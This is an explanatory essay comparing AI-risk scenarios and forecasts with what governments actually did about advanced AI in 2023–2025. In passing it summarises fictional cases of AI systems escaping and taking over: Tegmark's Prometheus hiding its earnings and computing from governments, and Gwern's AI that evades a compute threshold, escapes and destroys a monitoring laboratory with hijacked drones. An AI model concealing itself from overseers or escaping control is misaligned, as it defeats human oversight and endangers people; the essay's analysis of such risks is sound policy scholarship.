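# How earlier AI scenarios expected governments to respond, and what governments did in 2023–2025

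## The scenarios, the policies and how to compare them

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers, philosophers and novelists have written accounts of how machines more capable than people might arrive and what would follow. In many of these accounts, governments overlook the technology, start paying attention after a disaster, or take it out of private hands. For a long time nobody could check these expectations, because governments had almost no policies aimed specifically at advanced AI. That changed between 2023 and 2025, when Britain convened a summit of world leaders, the European Union passed a general AI law, one US president issued rules that the next one revoked, and American states began to legislate on their own.

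The older texts rely on two ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is one that far exceeds people. Comparing what people wrote about governments and these systems with what governments did takes some care, because few of the writers meant their work to be checked against events.

### Stories, forecasts, warnings and proposals

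A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, came close to making one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also made a conditional claim, which is a claim about what follows if something else happens first. Even if all governments understood the threat and feared it, he argued, the work would go on, because the economic and military advantage is so great that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky thought conditional claims were easier to make, because one can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a breakthrough but can rarely predict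 its timing more than a year or two ahead.

A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, and its author need not think it the most likely course. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote each year to 2026 as if the previous ones had happened. He fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. He explained in an interview (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that such texts are rare because a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims.

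If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). Even a writer with excellent judgement would therefore get at least one step wrong about nine times out of ten. Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, while detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine. That later scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", so at least one of them cannot happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues nevertheless said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later.

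So it makes little sense to grade a whole story as right or wrong. Stories written to illustrate a risk have a further problem, because the danger has to arrive, and it wouldn't if competent officials shut the project down early. The writer therefore has a reason to keep the government slow, distracted or offstage, regardless of how slow real governments are likely to be. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that most stories are written backwards from their endings, and wrote *What 2026 looks like* forwards to avoid this.

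Formal models simplify in a similar way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. It solves for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. Unexpectedly, the danger can also rise when teams have more information about one another, according to the abstract. The model leaves out regulators because it is about the teams, so it does not predict that regulators will stay away.

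Warnings are also awkward to score because a warning that works prevents what it predicts. In a footnote quoted in a LessWrong post, *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, *AI 2027* denies mixing prediction with recommendation and expresses hope that what it depicts "does not come to pass". If governments read *AI 2027* and act differently as a result, its predictions will score badly even though the warning worked.

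Policy proposals concern what governments ought to do, so a proposal that governments ignore is not a failed prediction. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed calls for regulation to slow AI development and leave more time to make it safe. In practice, though, proposals and forecasts overlap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called this claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet he spends much of the chapter arguing that such a project is the only sane option. The report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream. If the US government does launch one, his forecast will have come true partly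 because he advocated for it.

Two other texts from before 2023 predicted that the state would step in. In an essay on AI arms races, the Foundational Research Institute (2013) expected the US military to confiscate the leading private project at some point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed monitoring and nationalization (a state taking ownership of AI companies or their projects). *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces and criticizes that passage.

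| Author or text | Year | Written | Type of text | Role given to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Before 2023 | Essay with a dated forecast | Cannot stop progress, even if every government fears it |
| Shulman | 2009 | Before 2023 | Policy analysis | Possible regulator of the pace of development |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 2013 | Before 2023 | Formal model | None; rival teams race |
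| Foundational Research Institute | 2013 | Before 2023 | Essay with an undated forecast | US military confiscates a private project |
| Bostrom, quoted by Carrigan | 2014 | Before 2023 | Conditional claims in a book | Monitors researchers; may nationalize or outlaw projects |
| Yudkowsky | 2017 | Before 2023 | Argument and warning | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Before 2023 | Scenario | Chip export controls, patchy rules on AI propaganda, gridlock |
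| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | During the period | Forecast and argument | Leads a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | During the period | Scenario | US president weighs nationalization and holds off; China nationalizes |

The last two texts were written after some of the events in the record had already happened. Aschenbrenner mentions the Senate hearings, summits and voluntary company commitments of 2023, and *AI 2027* includes the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body founded after the first summit. Neither text can be credited with predicting these events, only with what it got right about later ones. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company briefs the AI Safety Institute in February 2027, but the real institute was renamed in June 2025, two months after publication.

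### What governments did

Most of the policies concern frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their time. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers often use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several of the American measures were executive orders, which are presidential directives to federal agencies. A later president can revoke them without asking Congress.

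- July 2023: Seven American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced safety institutes.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul.
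- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- November 2024: A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit.
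- June 2025: The US Commerce Department renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- July 2025: The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier-model transparency.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on frontier models.

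Some of these entries are more substantial than others. A hearing or a declaration takes a government little effort, and a commission's recommendation isn't binding. A reasonable standard for saying that a government "acted" is that it placed a legal duty on someone, committed serious money or set up a standing body with staff. The 2023 executive order, the AI Act and the safety institutes meet this standard. The voluntary commitments do not, although they may have helped bring about measures that did.

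### Five verdicts

Only a single claim can receive a verdict, so the first step is to extract the claim from its text and specify who is supposed to do what, by when and under what condition. The exact wording matters because a loose paraphrase of an old prediction can easily reverse its verdict. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Yudkowsky cites, respondents who were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked nearly the same question, about the full automation of all *occupations*, and their combined answer was 121 years, a difference of 77 years.

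A claim is *borne out* if the event it predicts happened in substance. *What 2026 looks like* describes the United States and China fighting over chips by 2024, with export controls and tariffs. Export controls did happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* dates them to late 2022, so the event counts as borne out even though the date was wrong. The direction of such errors is worth recording, because here the government moved about two years sooner than a writer who took AI very seriously had expected.

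A claim is *contradicted* when the record rules it out. For example, one substantial action before any disaster is enough to refute the claim that "governments will do nothing before a disaster", and Biden's reporting requirement was such an action. A defender might revise the claim to "nothing adequate", which this action alone doesn't refute. But that is a different claim, and testing it requires a standard of adequacy written down before looking at the results.

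The claim "after a disaster, governments will seize the labs" gets the verdict *condition not met*, because no AI disaster on the scale these writers had in mind took place in 2023–2025. The absence of seizures in those years therefore isn't evidence for or against the claim. Vinge's claim about a world in which every government is in deadly fear of AI gets the same verdict, since nothing like that fear has existed.

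Some claims are *too vague to score*, and Bostrom's passage contains one of these alongside a claim that can be tested. Bostrom wrote that if prestigious scientists commonly believed superintelligence might be just around the corner, the major intelligence agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it. This is the testable claim, though people could dispute who counts as a prestigious scientist. (The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by the time *AI 2027* appeared, but they have a commercial interest in the technology.) Bostrom then says that a sufficiently advanced project "could then be promptly nationalized", and almost any course of events is compatible with "could". Carrigan objects that the passage is politically naive, mainly because it assumes that technology firms aren't already tied to the national security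 apparatus. If Carrigan is right, even "nationalized" is less precise than it seems, because the industry was never purely private.

The last verdict is *still open*, for claims whose time has not run out. The deadline for Aschenbrenner's claim about a government project is the end of 2028. The project will be hard to recognize because Aschenbrenner allows that it might look like the Pentagon's ordinary relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and AI companies already hold defense contracts. The chapter's more specific markers make a fairer test: the leading labs merge their efforts, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and the core research team moves to a secure site. The Foundational Research Institute's claim about confiscation is also open. Confiscation would be recognizable if it happened, but "at some point" sets no deadline, so events could confirm the claim but never refute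 it.

### Silence, and the stage of the technology

In every comparison, a scenario's omission of an institution should not be read as a prediction that the institution won't exist. Vinge (1993) didn't mention that Britain would one day employ civil servants to test chatbots, but he wasn't trying to list future agencies. Yudkowsky's essay is especially easy to misread in this way. Grace (2021) restates its thesis as the claim that no AI development will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable. That thesis is about what people feel able to say in front of one another. Readers may suspect that governments would be paralysed too, but that is their own inference. An omission means more when an author set out to describe politics year by year, as Kokotajlo did, but even then it shows only that the author didn't think of something, not that the author ruled it out.

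The other caution is that many of the scenarios describe systems far stronger than those of 2023–2025, so the policies of those years may be responses to an earlier stage of AI development. Training compute gives a rough measure of the gap. *AI 2027* puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP. It puts its fictional Agent-1, the first system in the story that greatly speeds up AI research, at 4×10^27, or 200 times as much. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Both thresholds are within a factor of five of GPT-4, which suggests that officials were writing rules for existing models and roughly the next generation.

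The absence of a takeover in 2024 therefore doesn't refute a prediction that one would happen just before superintelligence. But the claim that governments would notice nothing until the very end also covers the early stage, so it can now be checked against the record.

Small first steps are also poor evidence about what comes later. Aschenbrenner recounts that after Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the US government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay. Someone grading the prediction "the United States will build an atomic bomb as a state project" in 1940 would have had only that committee and grant as evidence. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

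## Governments that do not notice

The idea that governments would not notice the arrival of advanced AI combines three claims. The first is that officials do not know anyone is close to building such a system (*ignorance*). The second is that they know, or have had fair warning, and do nothing (*inaction*). The third is that they know and act, but their actions make no difference (*futility*). Evidence that refutes one claim may not refute the others. For example, if officials pass a law that has no effect, that is evidence against ignorance but not against futility.

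### Ignorance in Tegmark, futility in Gwern and Vinge

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story that the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret group inside a large company, the Omega Team, has built an AI called Prometheus whose best skill is programming other AI systems. They set it to redesigning itself at 9 a.m., and by early afternoon its fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks. Prometheus then earns money on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, under thousands of invented names. The team caps these earnings at about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention. Later it hides its computing in "green data centers" owned by shell companies, and it runs a film business whose supposed suppliers are in towns that few journalists would visit. When outsiders start to speculate that somebody has strong AI, hired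 spokespeople deflect the speculation.

In Tegmark's story, the chief executive warns the team that powerful governments, if they found out, would do almost anything to shut the project down or steal its code, and mentions kidnapping. Tegmark assumes that an informed state would be formidable, and the plot depends on keeping governments uninformed. Powerful people eventually resist the changes around them, but they can't agree on what to demand, and an alliance of Omega companies gradually takes over the work of national governments. Resistance is futile by then only because nobody in office knew what was going on during the first years.

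In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022) imagined governments that had already regulated AI training. After an accident with an earlier system, an agreement called the Taipei Entente requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, give a month's notice and get an ethics board's approval. (A petaflop-day is one day of computing at 10^15 operations per second.) The authorities chose that limit because the earlier accident took more than 75,000 petaflop-days. A researcher at a fictional technology company keeps his experiment under the limit, partly to avoid the delay, and doesn't care whether a better method could now produce the same result with less computing. His experiment produces an AI that escapes and takes over the world.

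The state in Gwern's story also has a powerful AI, at a national laboratory. It consists of many weaker models whose messages people can read and check, which makes it safe but slow. It picks up strange patterns in financial markets and social media, and many hours later it tells its overseers to push the big red button. The middle managers who read this have no authority to do so. They are allowed to check for a false alarm, so they start a second run. The escaped AI then destroys the laboratory with hijacked drones. Later that week, much of the internet shuts down under old emergency plans. The shutdown takes the companies that obey regulations offline and causes a global recession, but most of the networks the AI uses keep running.

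The governments in Gwern's story were stricter than the real ones. Their threshold works out to about 4.3×10^24 operations, less than half the EU's and about a twenty-third of the one in Biden's order. The story described such a threshold, the central part of the real rules, the year before Biden signed his order. It also identified a weakness that the real thresholds share, which is that any fixed number becomes too lenient as training methods improve. Officials in Brussels and Washington had the power to revise their thresholds, but nobody in the story seems to use such a power.

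Vinge held the strongest version of the futility view, that progress would continue even if every government were afraid of it. He expected people to see what was coming, as automation replaced higher and higher-level jobs and the idea of superhuman machines became commonplace as they got closer. But he thought the triggering event would be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. Both can be true, because a government can follow a technology for decades and still misjudge when it will become dangerous.

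### Why officials might not know

A government could plausibly remain unaware if the project is secret, if there are few visible signs of progress, and if the AI goes from harmless to overwhelming very quickly. AI researchers call this transition a *takeoff*. Tegmark's story depends on all three premises. Gwern's doesn't require deliberate secrecy, because the company doesn't know what it has made either; the decisive change in the AI appears as a small bump on a graph at three in the morning, when nobody is looking.

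The assumption that developers would work in secret proved the least accurate. OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it, then released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Much of this openness came from the need for money. The Omega Team earns enough to fund itself within a weekend, but real developers needed billions of dollars from investors long before their models could earn it back, and investors want to see evidence of progress. Officials could learn about the state of the art by reading the papers or opening an account. Bostrom had discussed whether intelligence agencies could find a project that was trying to hide, but that question hardly came up.

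A model can still be secret between its training and its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months the public knew only weaker systems. Such a delay is harmless if progress is gradual, but in Gwern's story only about a month passes between the experiment and the launch of the world's remaining nuclear missiles.

The premise of a fast takeoff remains untested, so its verdict is "condition not met". Takeoff stories describe what happens once AI systems can improve themselves with little human help, and the systems released from 2019 to 2023 could not. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 over those four years, which happened largely in public, therefore does not test the premise.

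Hundreds of millions of people have now used a chatbot, so AI progress is easy to see, but people can see it without recognizing the danger. Someone who watched ChatGPT write a passable school essay in 2022 had learned something about the future of AI, though informed people disagreed about what. In 2017, Yudkowsky doubted that visible advances would lead people to agree there was reason for alarm. Once the signs are public, the question is whether officials who can see them will act.

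### Muehlhauser's question about elites

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser asked on the forum LessWrong whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine". He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. His own answer, which he repeated in a follow-up post (Muehlhauser 2013, *Elites and AI*), was "probably not". He nevertheless set out a case for optimism, with a structure he credited to Shulman:

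1. AI will probably give visible signals before it arrives.
2. If elites see such signals, they will probably take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, things will go fine.

The three steps of the argument are that governments will notice, that they will act, and that their actions will have an effect. Each step contradicts one part of the pessimistic picture, so the argument is a convenient way to see how much of that picture has survived.

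In support of the first step, Muehlhauser noted that performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and that new ideas often take years of tinkering before they work. He still put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10%. Events so far have supported the step, but they don't show that his estimate was wrong, because an outcome with a little over a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

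The second step rests on precedent and self-interest. Governments took effective measures against the risk of asteroid impacts and spent heavily on climate change, and uncontrolled AI would threaten the people in power personally. Muehlhauser replied that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He had some evidence from MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), for which Jonah Sinick compared the invention of AGI with past events. Sinick and Muehlhauser looked for six features in these events, including an unpredictable date, little prior experience, a hard coordination problem and strong personal incentives for policy-makers to succeed. Climate change was a poor match, partly because its harms fall mostly on poor countries and not on policy-makers.

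The financial crisis of 2008 was a better match, and a discouraging one. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet they failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick suggested two reasons that could also apply to AI. Senior officials were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, as when they ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some of the risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could assume that another was responsible. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will cope with AI. The investigation was shallow by his and Muehlhauser's own account, and it relied on a single book for this case. By contrast, the response to ozone-depleting chemicals may be a case where governments dealt with a global risk surprisingly quickly, but Sinick and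 Muehlhauser didn't study it closely.

Sinick stayed optimistic. In the follow-up post, Muehlhauser quotes him arguing that even people who don't care about the distant future have reason to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was also hopeful. In his main scenario, governments grow more concerned about safety as it becomes clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with people across the board will soon be available. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and work on controlling it, probably too late to matter.

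Christiano and Dai both allow for governments that notice, but they differ on how early this happens and whether it helps. Christiano's description fits the record better so far, since official attention surged in 2023, soon after capable models went on public sale and with no AGI in sight. Dai's description, in which governments notice at the last minute, can't be judged until we know when that was. These quotations are also weak evidence of how common each view was, because Muehlhauser gathered what he and two interns happened to find.

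He thought the safety measures in the third step would probably be insufficient. Nothing that happened in 2023–2025 settles whether he was right, because the systems that would really test such measures did not exist yet.

### What officials were doing before ChatGPT

Ignorance is a poor description of governments' attitude to AI, because official interest was already strong well before ChatGPT. In May 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT's release, the Obama administration chartered a subcommittee on AI whose tasks included watching for important milestones in the field. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the subcommittee's members, which included the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, along with less obvious bodies such as the Social Security Administration.

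The council also considered the danger that the scenario writers had in mind. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage, which describes machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding or control, with extinction as the worst outcome. The council concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

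That argument is reasonable for some policies, such as funding research into reliable software, which is worth paying for either way. It is weaker for measures that make sense mainly if very capable systems are dangerous, such as making companies report their largest training runs, as Biden did seven years later. In the council's covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith, two of Obama's senior technology advisers, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). Yet the same document cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The council called such predictions highly uncertain and presumably gave this one little weight.

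Obama made a similar argument in an interview with *Wired* that month. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* reports that he had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, and to worry about hostile actors breaking into computer systems. In a passage MIRI quotes, he said there was some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if it took three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and figure it out. This is the optimistic case from 2013, with both the signals and the response expected to come later.

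The warnings had also reached the White House. Its science office held a workshop on safety and control in June 2016 and received 161 responses to a public request for information. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed four research topics, including how to keep a capable AI from resisting interruption. A Boeing employee wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, though it also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

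An official who read all this in 2016 and decided to wait agreed with most of the field. Much of the official calm came from the experts, which I think is the detail that accounts of inattentive governments most often omit.

 

Not every expert agreed. Bill Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* argued that the White House had made weak recommendations because it underestimated the technology. For example, the White House wanted transparency about how federally funded state and local systems make decisions, while Hibbard, who had argued for democratic control over AI development in a 2002 book, wanted transparency about the purpose of all advanced AI.

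Judging roughly by its contents page, the National Science and Technology Council's October 2016 report gave higher priority to self-driving cars and drones, which get about five of its 35 pages, than to safety and control, which get about three. Even the summary of the safety discussion is mostly about machines that work in the laboratory and then meet unpredictable conditions outside it. Two months later, the White House published a whole report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers whom automation would hurt.

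Competition with China became the main American theme after that. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research by 2026. They took misuse seriously, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and wanted only humans to be able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Concern that an AI might escape its developers' control did not drive their recommendations.

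Other national strategies had a similar balance. Canada's 2017 strategy put C$125 million into research and talent. China's plan from the same year aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, though it also called for AI to remain safe and controllable. The law the EU proposed in 2021 dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing.

So governments did notice AI, and they responded with money, commissions and strategies. The claim that they failed to act is much closer to the truth about loss of control, which American officials had heard about, discussed in print and put off.

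Britain was a partial exception. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The strategy committed officials to assessing such risks but imposed no duties on developers. Britain took this small step more than a year before ChatGPT's release and without an accident like the one that produced Gwern's Taipei Entente.

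## Disaster as the trigger for action

Many writers expected governments to put off dealing with the problem until something went badly wrong. Researchers use the term *warning shot* for a harmful but survivable AI incident that could alert governments to a larger danger. The idea that governments are waiting for one combines the claim that no serious action comes before a disaster (*delay*) with the claim that a disaster brings adequate action (*awakening*).

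Someone can hold either claim without the other. In Gwern's story, governments regulate AI training only after an accident, and their rules then fail to prevent a worse one. This outcome fits delay but contradicts awakening. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued against awakening in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). A commenter replied with a list of threats that governments had handled sensibly, or at least forcefully. It included the Y2K computer bug, which they worked on for years before the date arrived, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the US Congress created an airport security agency within ten weeks. Someone persuaded by both examples would reject delay and accept awakening.

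The size of a government's response to a disaster is much easier to judge than its adequacy. The American response to the September 11 attacks was enormous, and people still argue about how much of it made anyone safer. Adequacy is even harder to judge for AI, because nobody yet knows what would be enough.

A *fire alarm*, in this debate, is a sign that everybody accepts as proof that AGI is close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a lab as a typical warning shot, and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical fire alarm, provided people already agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but people had never agreed on what that would mean. The term is also hard to define. *AI fire alarm scenarios* settles for something that makes 90% of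 AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who had written a popular book on AI alignment.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky took the comparison from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room as smoke seeped in. They responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors sat nearby pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky concludes that people are mostly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

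He argues that with AI, every sign will be open to dispute. When a machine does something impressive, the task may have been easier than people thought. People mostly learned about chess from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Even those closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later.

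The argument also depends on the premise that people won't act on disputed signs while everyone around them looks calm. Yudkowsky proposes a test for anyone who feels too unsure about AGI to support some policy. They imagine being just as unsure, but in a world where everyone else has the same doubts and thinks the policy is right. If supporting the policy feels easy in that world, doubt about AGI wasn't what held them back.

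He concluded that there would be no agreed moment to act before AGI arrived. He also expected that, when only the last piece of AGI was missing, heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about extinction. The evidence so far is against this second prediction, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. But the argument depends on experts disagreeing in public, and they continued to do so. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, kept dismissing fears of extinction.

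Yudkowsky has a separate principle about what happens after a disaster, which he calls the *law of continued failure*. Under this law, an institution that fails massively at something obvious will not become competent after one more shock. His example is a country that protects bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit number, apparently the American Social Security number. He reasons that if the country were capable of fixing this after a disaster, it would have been capable of avoiding it.

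This seems too strong as a general rule. In July 1962 American newspapers reported that a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market while it was causing severe birth defects abroad. Within three months Congress had passed a law, based on a stalled bill, that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Yudkowsky allows an exception for systems that already do most things right, and the drug regulator may have been one. It had staff, legal powers and a habit of refusing approval. No American agency had comparable powers over AI when ChatGPT appeared.

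Nuclear weapons are a harder case for pessimists. In one of a series of conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested to Yudkowsky that a Yudkowsky of the 1930s would have called the real history of these weapons "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky agreed that it had gone surprisingly well, because the great powers became serious and stopped fighting the largest wars they could. He thought AI lacked the features that had made this possible. Uranium and centrifuges are hard to get, and nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. But more capable AI makes its owners richer until, at some unmarked point, it becomes catastrophic.

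Ngo accepted that AI would be harder to control because it is much more useful. But he expected people to find new ways of controlling it as they learned how it worked, just as the details of uranium enrichment had made arms control easier to plan. For example, tracking computing power had seemed much less promising before modern machine learning. Yudkowsky replied that having more parts doesn't in itself make a technology easier for governments to control. If Yudkowsky is right about the money, a government could fully understand the danger and still do too little.

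### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubted that fire alarms work this way in actual fires. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was ringing and people sitting with calm actors still stayed where they were. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, all in its restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals.

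Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she thinks it slows their response to danger without preventing it. Usually someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone gets up to look, and concern spreads. She gives examples of societies doing the same. Several countries banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 scientific report found strong support for a theory that was still unproven. Biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them became worried, though other scientists objected until the end.

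If these cases are typical, people don't generally delay acting on risks. The disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky then depends on whether concern about AI can build up fast enough. Grace is only cautiously hopeful that it can, and says the usual process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

Grace's most useful point for politics is that people build alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings largely because some authority decided long ago that they must. Whoever made that rule did so when there was no fire, so making it didn't make them look frightened. Grace also thought that a famous scientist such as Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem would work more like an alarm than any technical advance would, because someone respected would then have taken responsibility for the judgement. Events in the spring of 2023 fit that description fairly well.

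### The pandemic as a test case

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to examine the hope that AGI would be safer if it arrived gradually rather than suddenly. Following Christiano, she defines a gradual arrival, or slow takeoff, as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. She notes that a slow takeoff should let institutions learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.

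Governments had all these advantages with the coronavirus, and Krakovna argues that most wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but its lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. People were still calling it "just like the flu" in March 2020. She concludes that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

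Buying masks in advance doesn't require any new science, so failing to do it fits the "Law of Earlier Failure" that Yudkowsky describes in another of his conversations with Ngo. Under this law, people usually fail before they reach the part of a problem that is fun to imagine failing at.

Soares treated the aftermath of the pandemic as a rehearsal for AI. In early 2021 he had advised people to work on pandemic policy, especially on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. By his account, this research continues mainly because a handful of scientists find it interesting, whereas enormous economic interests drive AI. He argued that if governments couldn't ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed millions, they would not coordinate on AI. A year and a half later, he judged that the effort had achieved almost nothing.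 Commenters mentioned that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a larger bill. One commenter based in Britain, however, had found policy work there easy and effective.

The analogy with Covid-19 is imperfect because countries differed enormously in how well they coped. Bad government responses were common but not inevitable, and Taiwan and New Zealand had far fewer deaths in the first year than most of Europe. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and good policy in Taiwan or New Zealand would do little to restrain them.

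The timescale is different too. Most governments took drastic measures within about two months of the first warnings, which was too slow for a virus whose cases doubled every few days but would be quick for a technology that develops over years. But the virus forced every government to make a decision that spring, and decisions about a danger that grows over years are easier to postpone.

The pandemic, Soares's own test case, did eventually lead to some of the action he wanted. In May 2025 Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and later that month most of the world's governments, without the United States, adopted a pandemic agreement. The American measure came five years after the virus and was partly political, because the virus's possible origin in a laboratory had become a partisan cause. In a later comment Krakovna saw some improvement during the pandemic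 itself, as governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She thought disasters with weaker AI systems could give institutions similar practice.

### From ChatGPT to the summer of 2023

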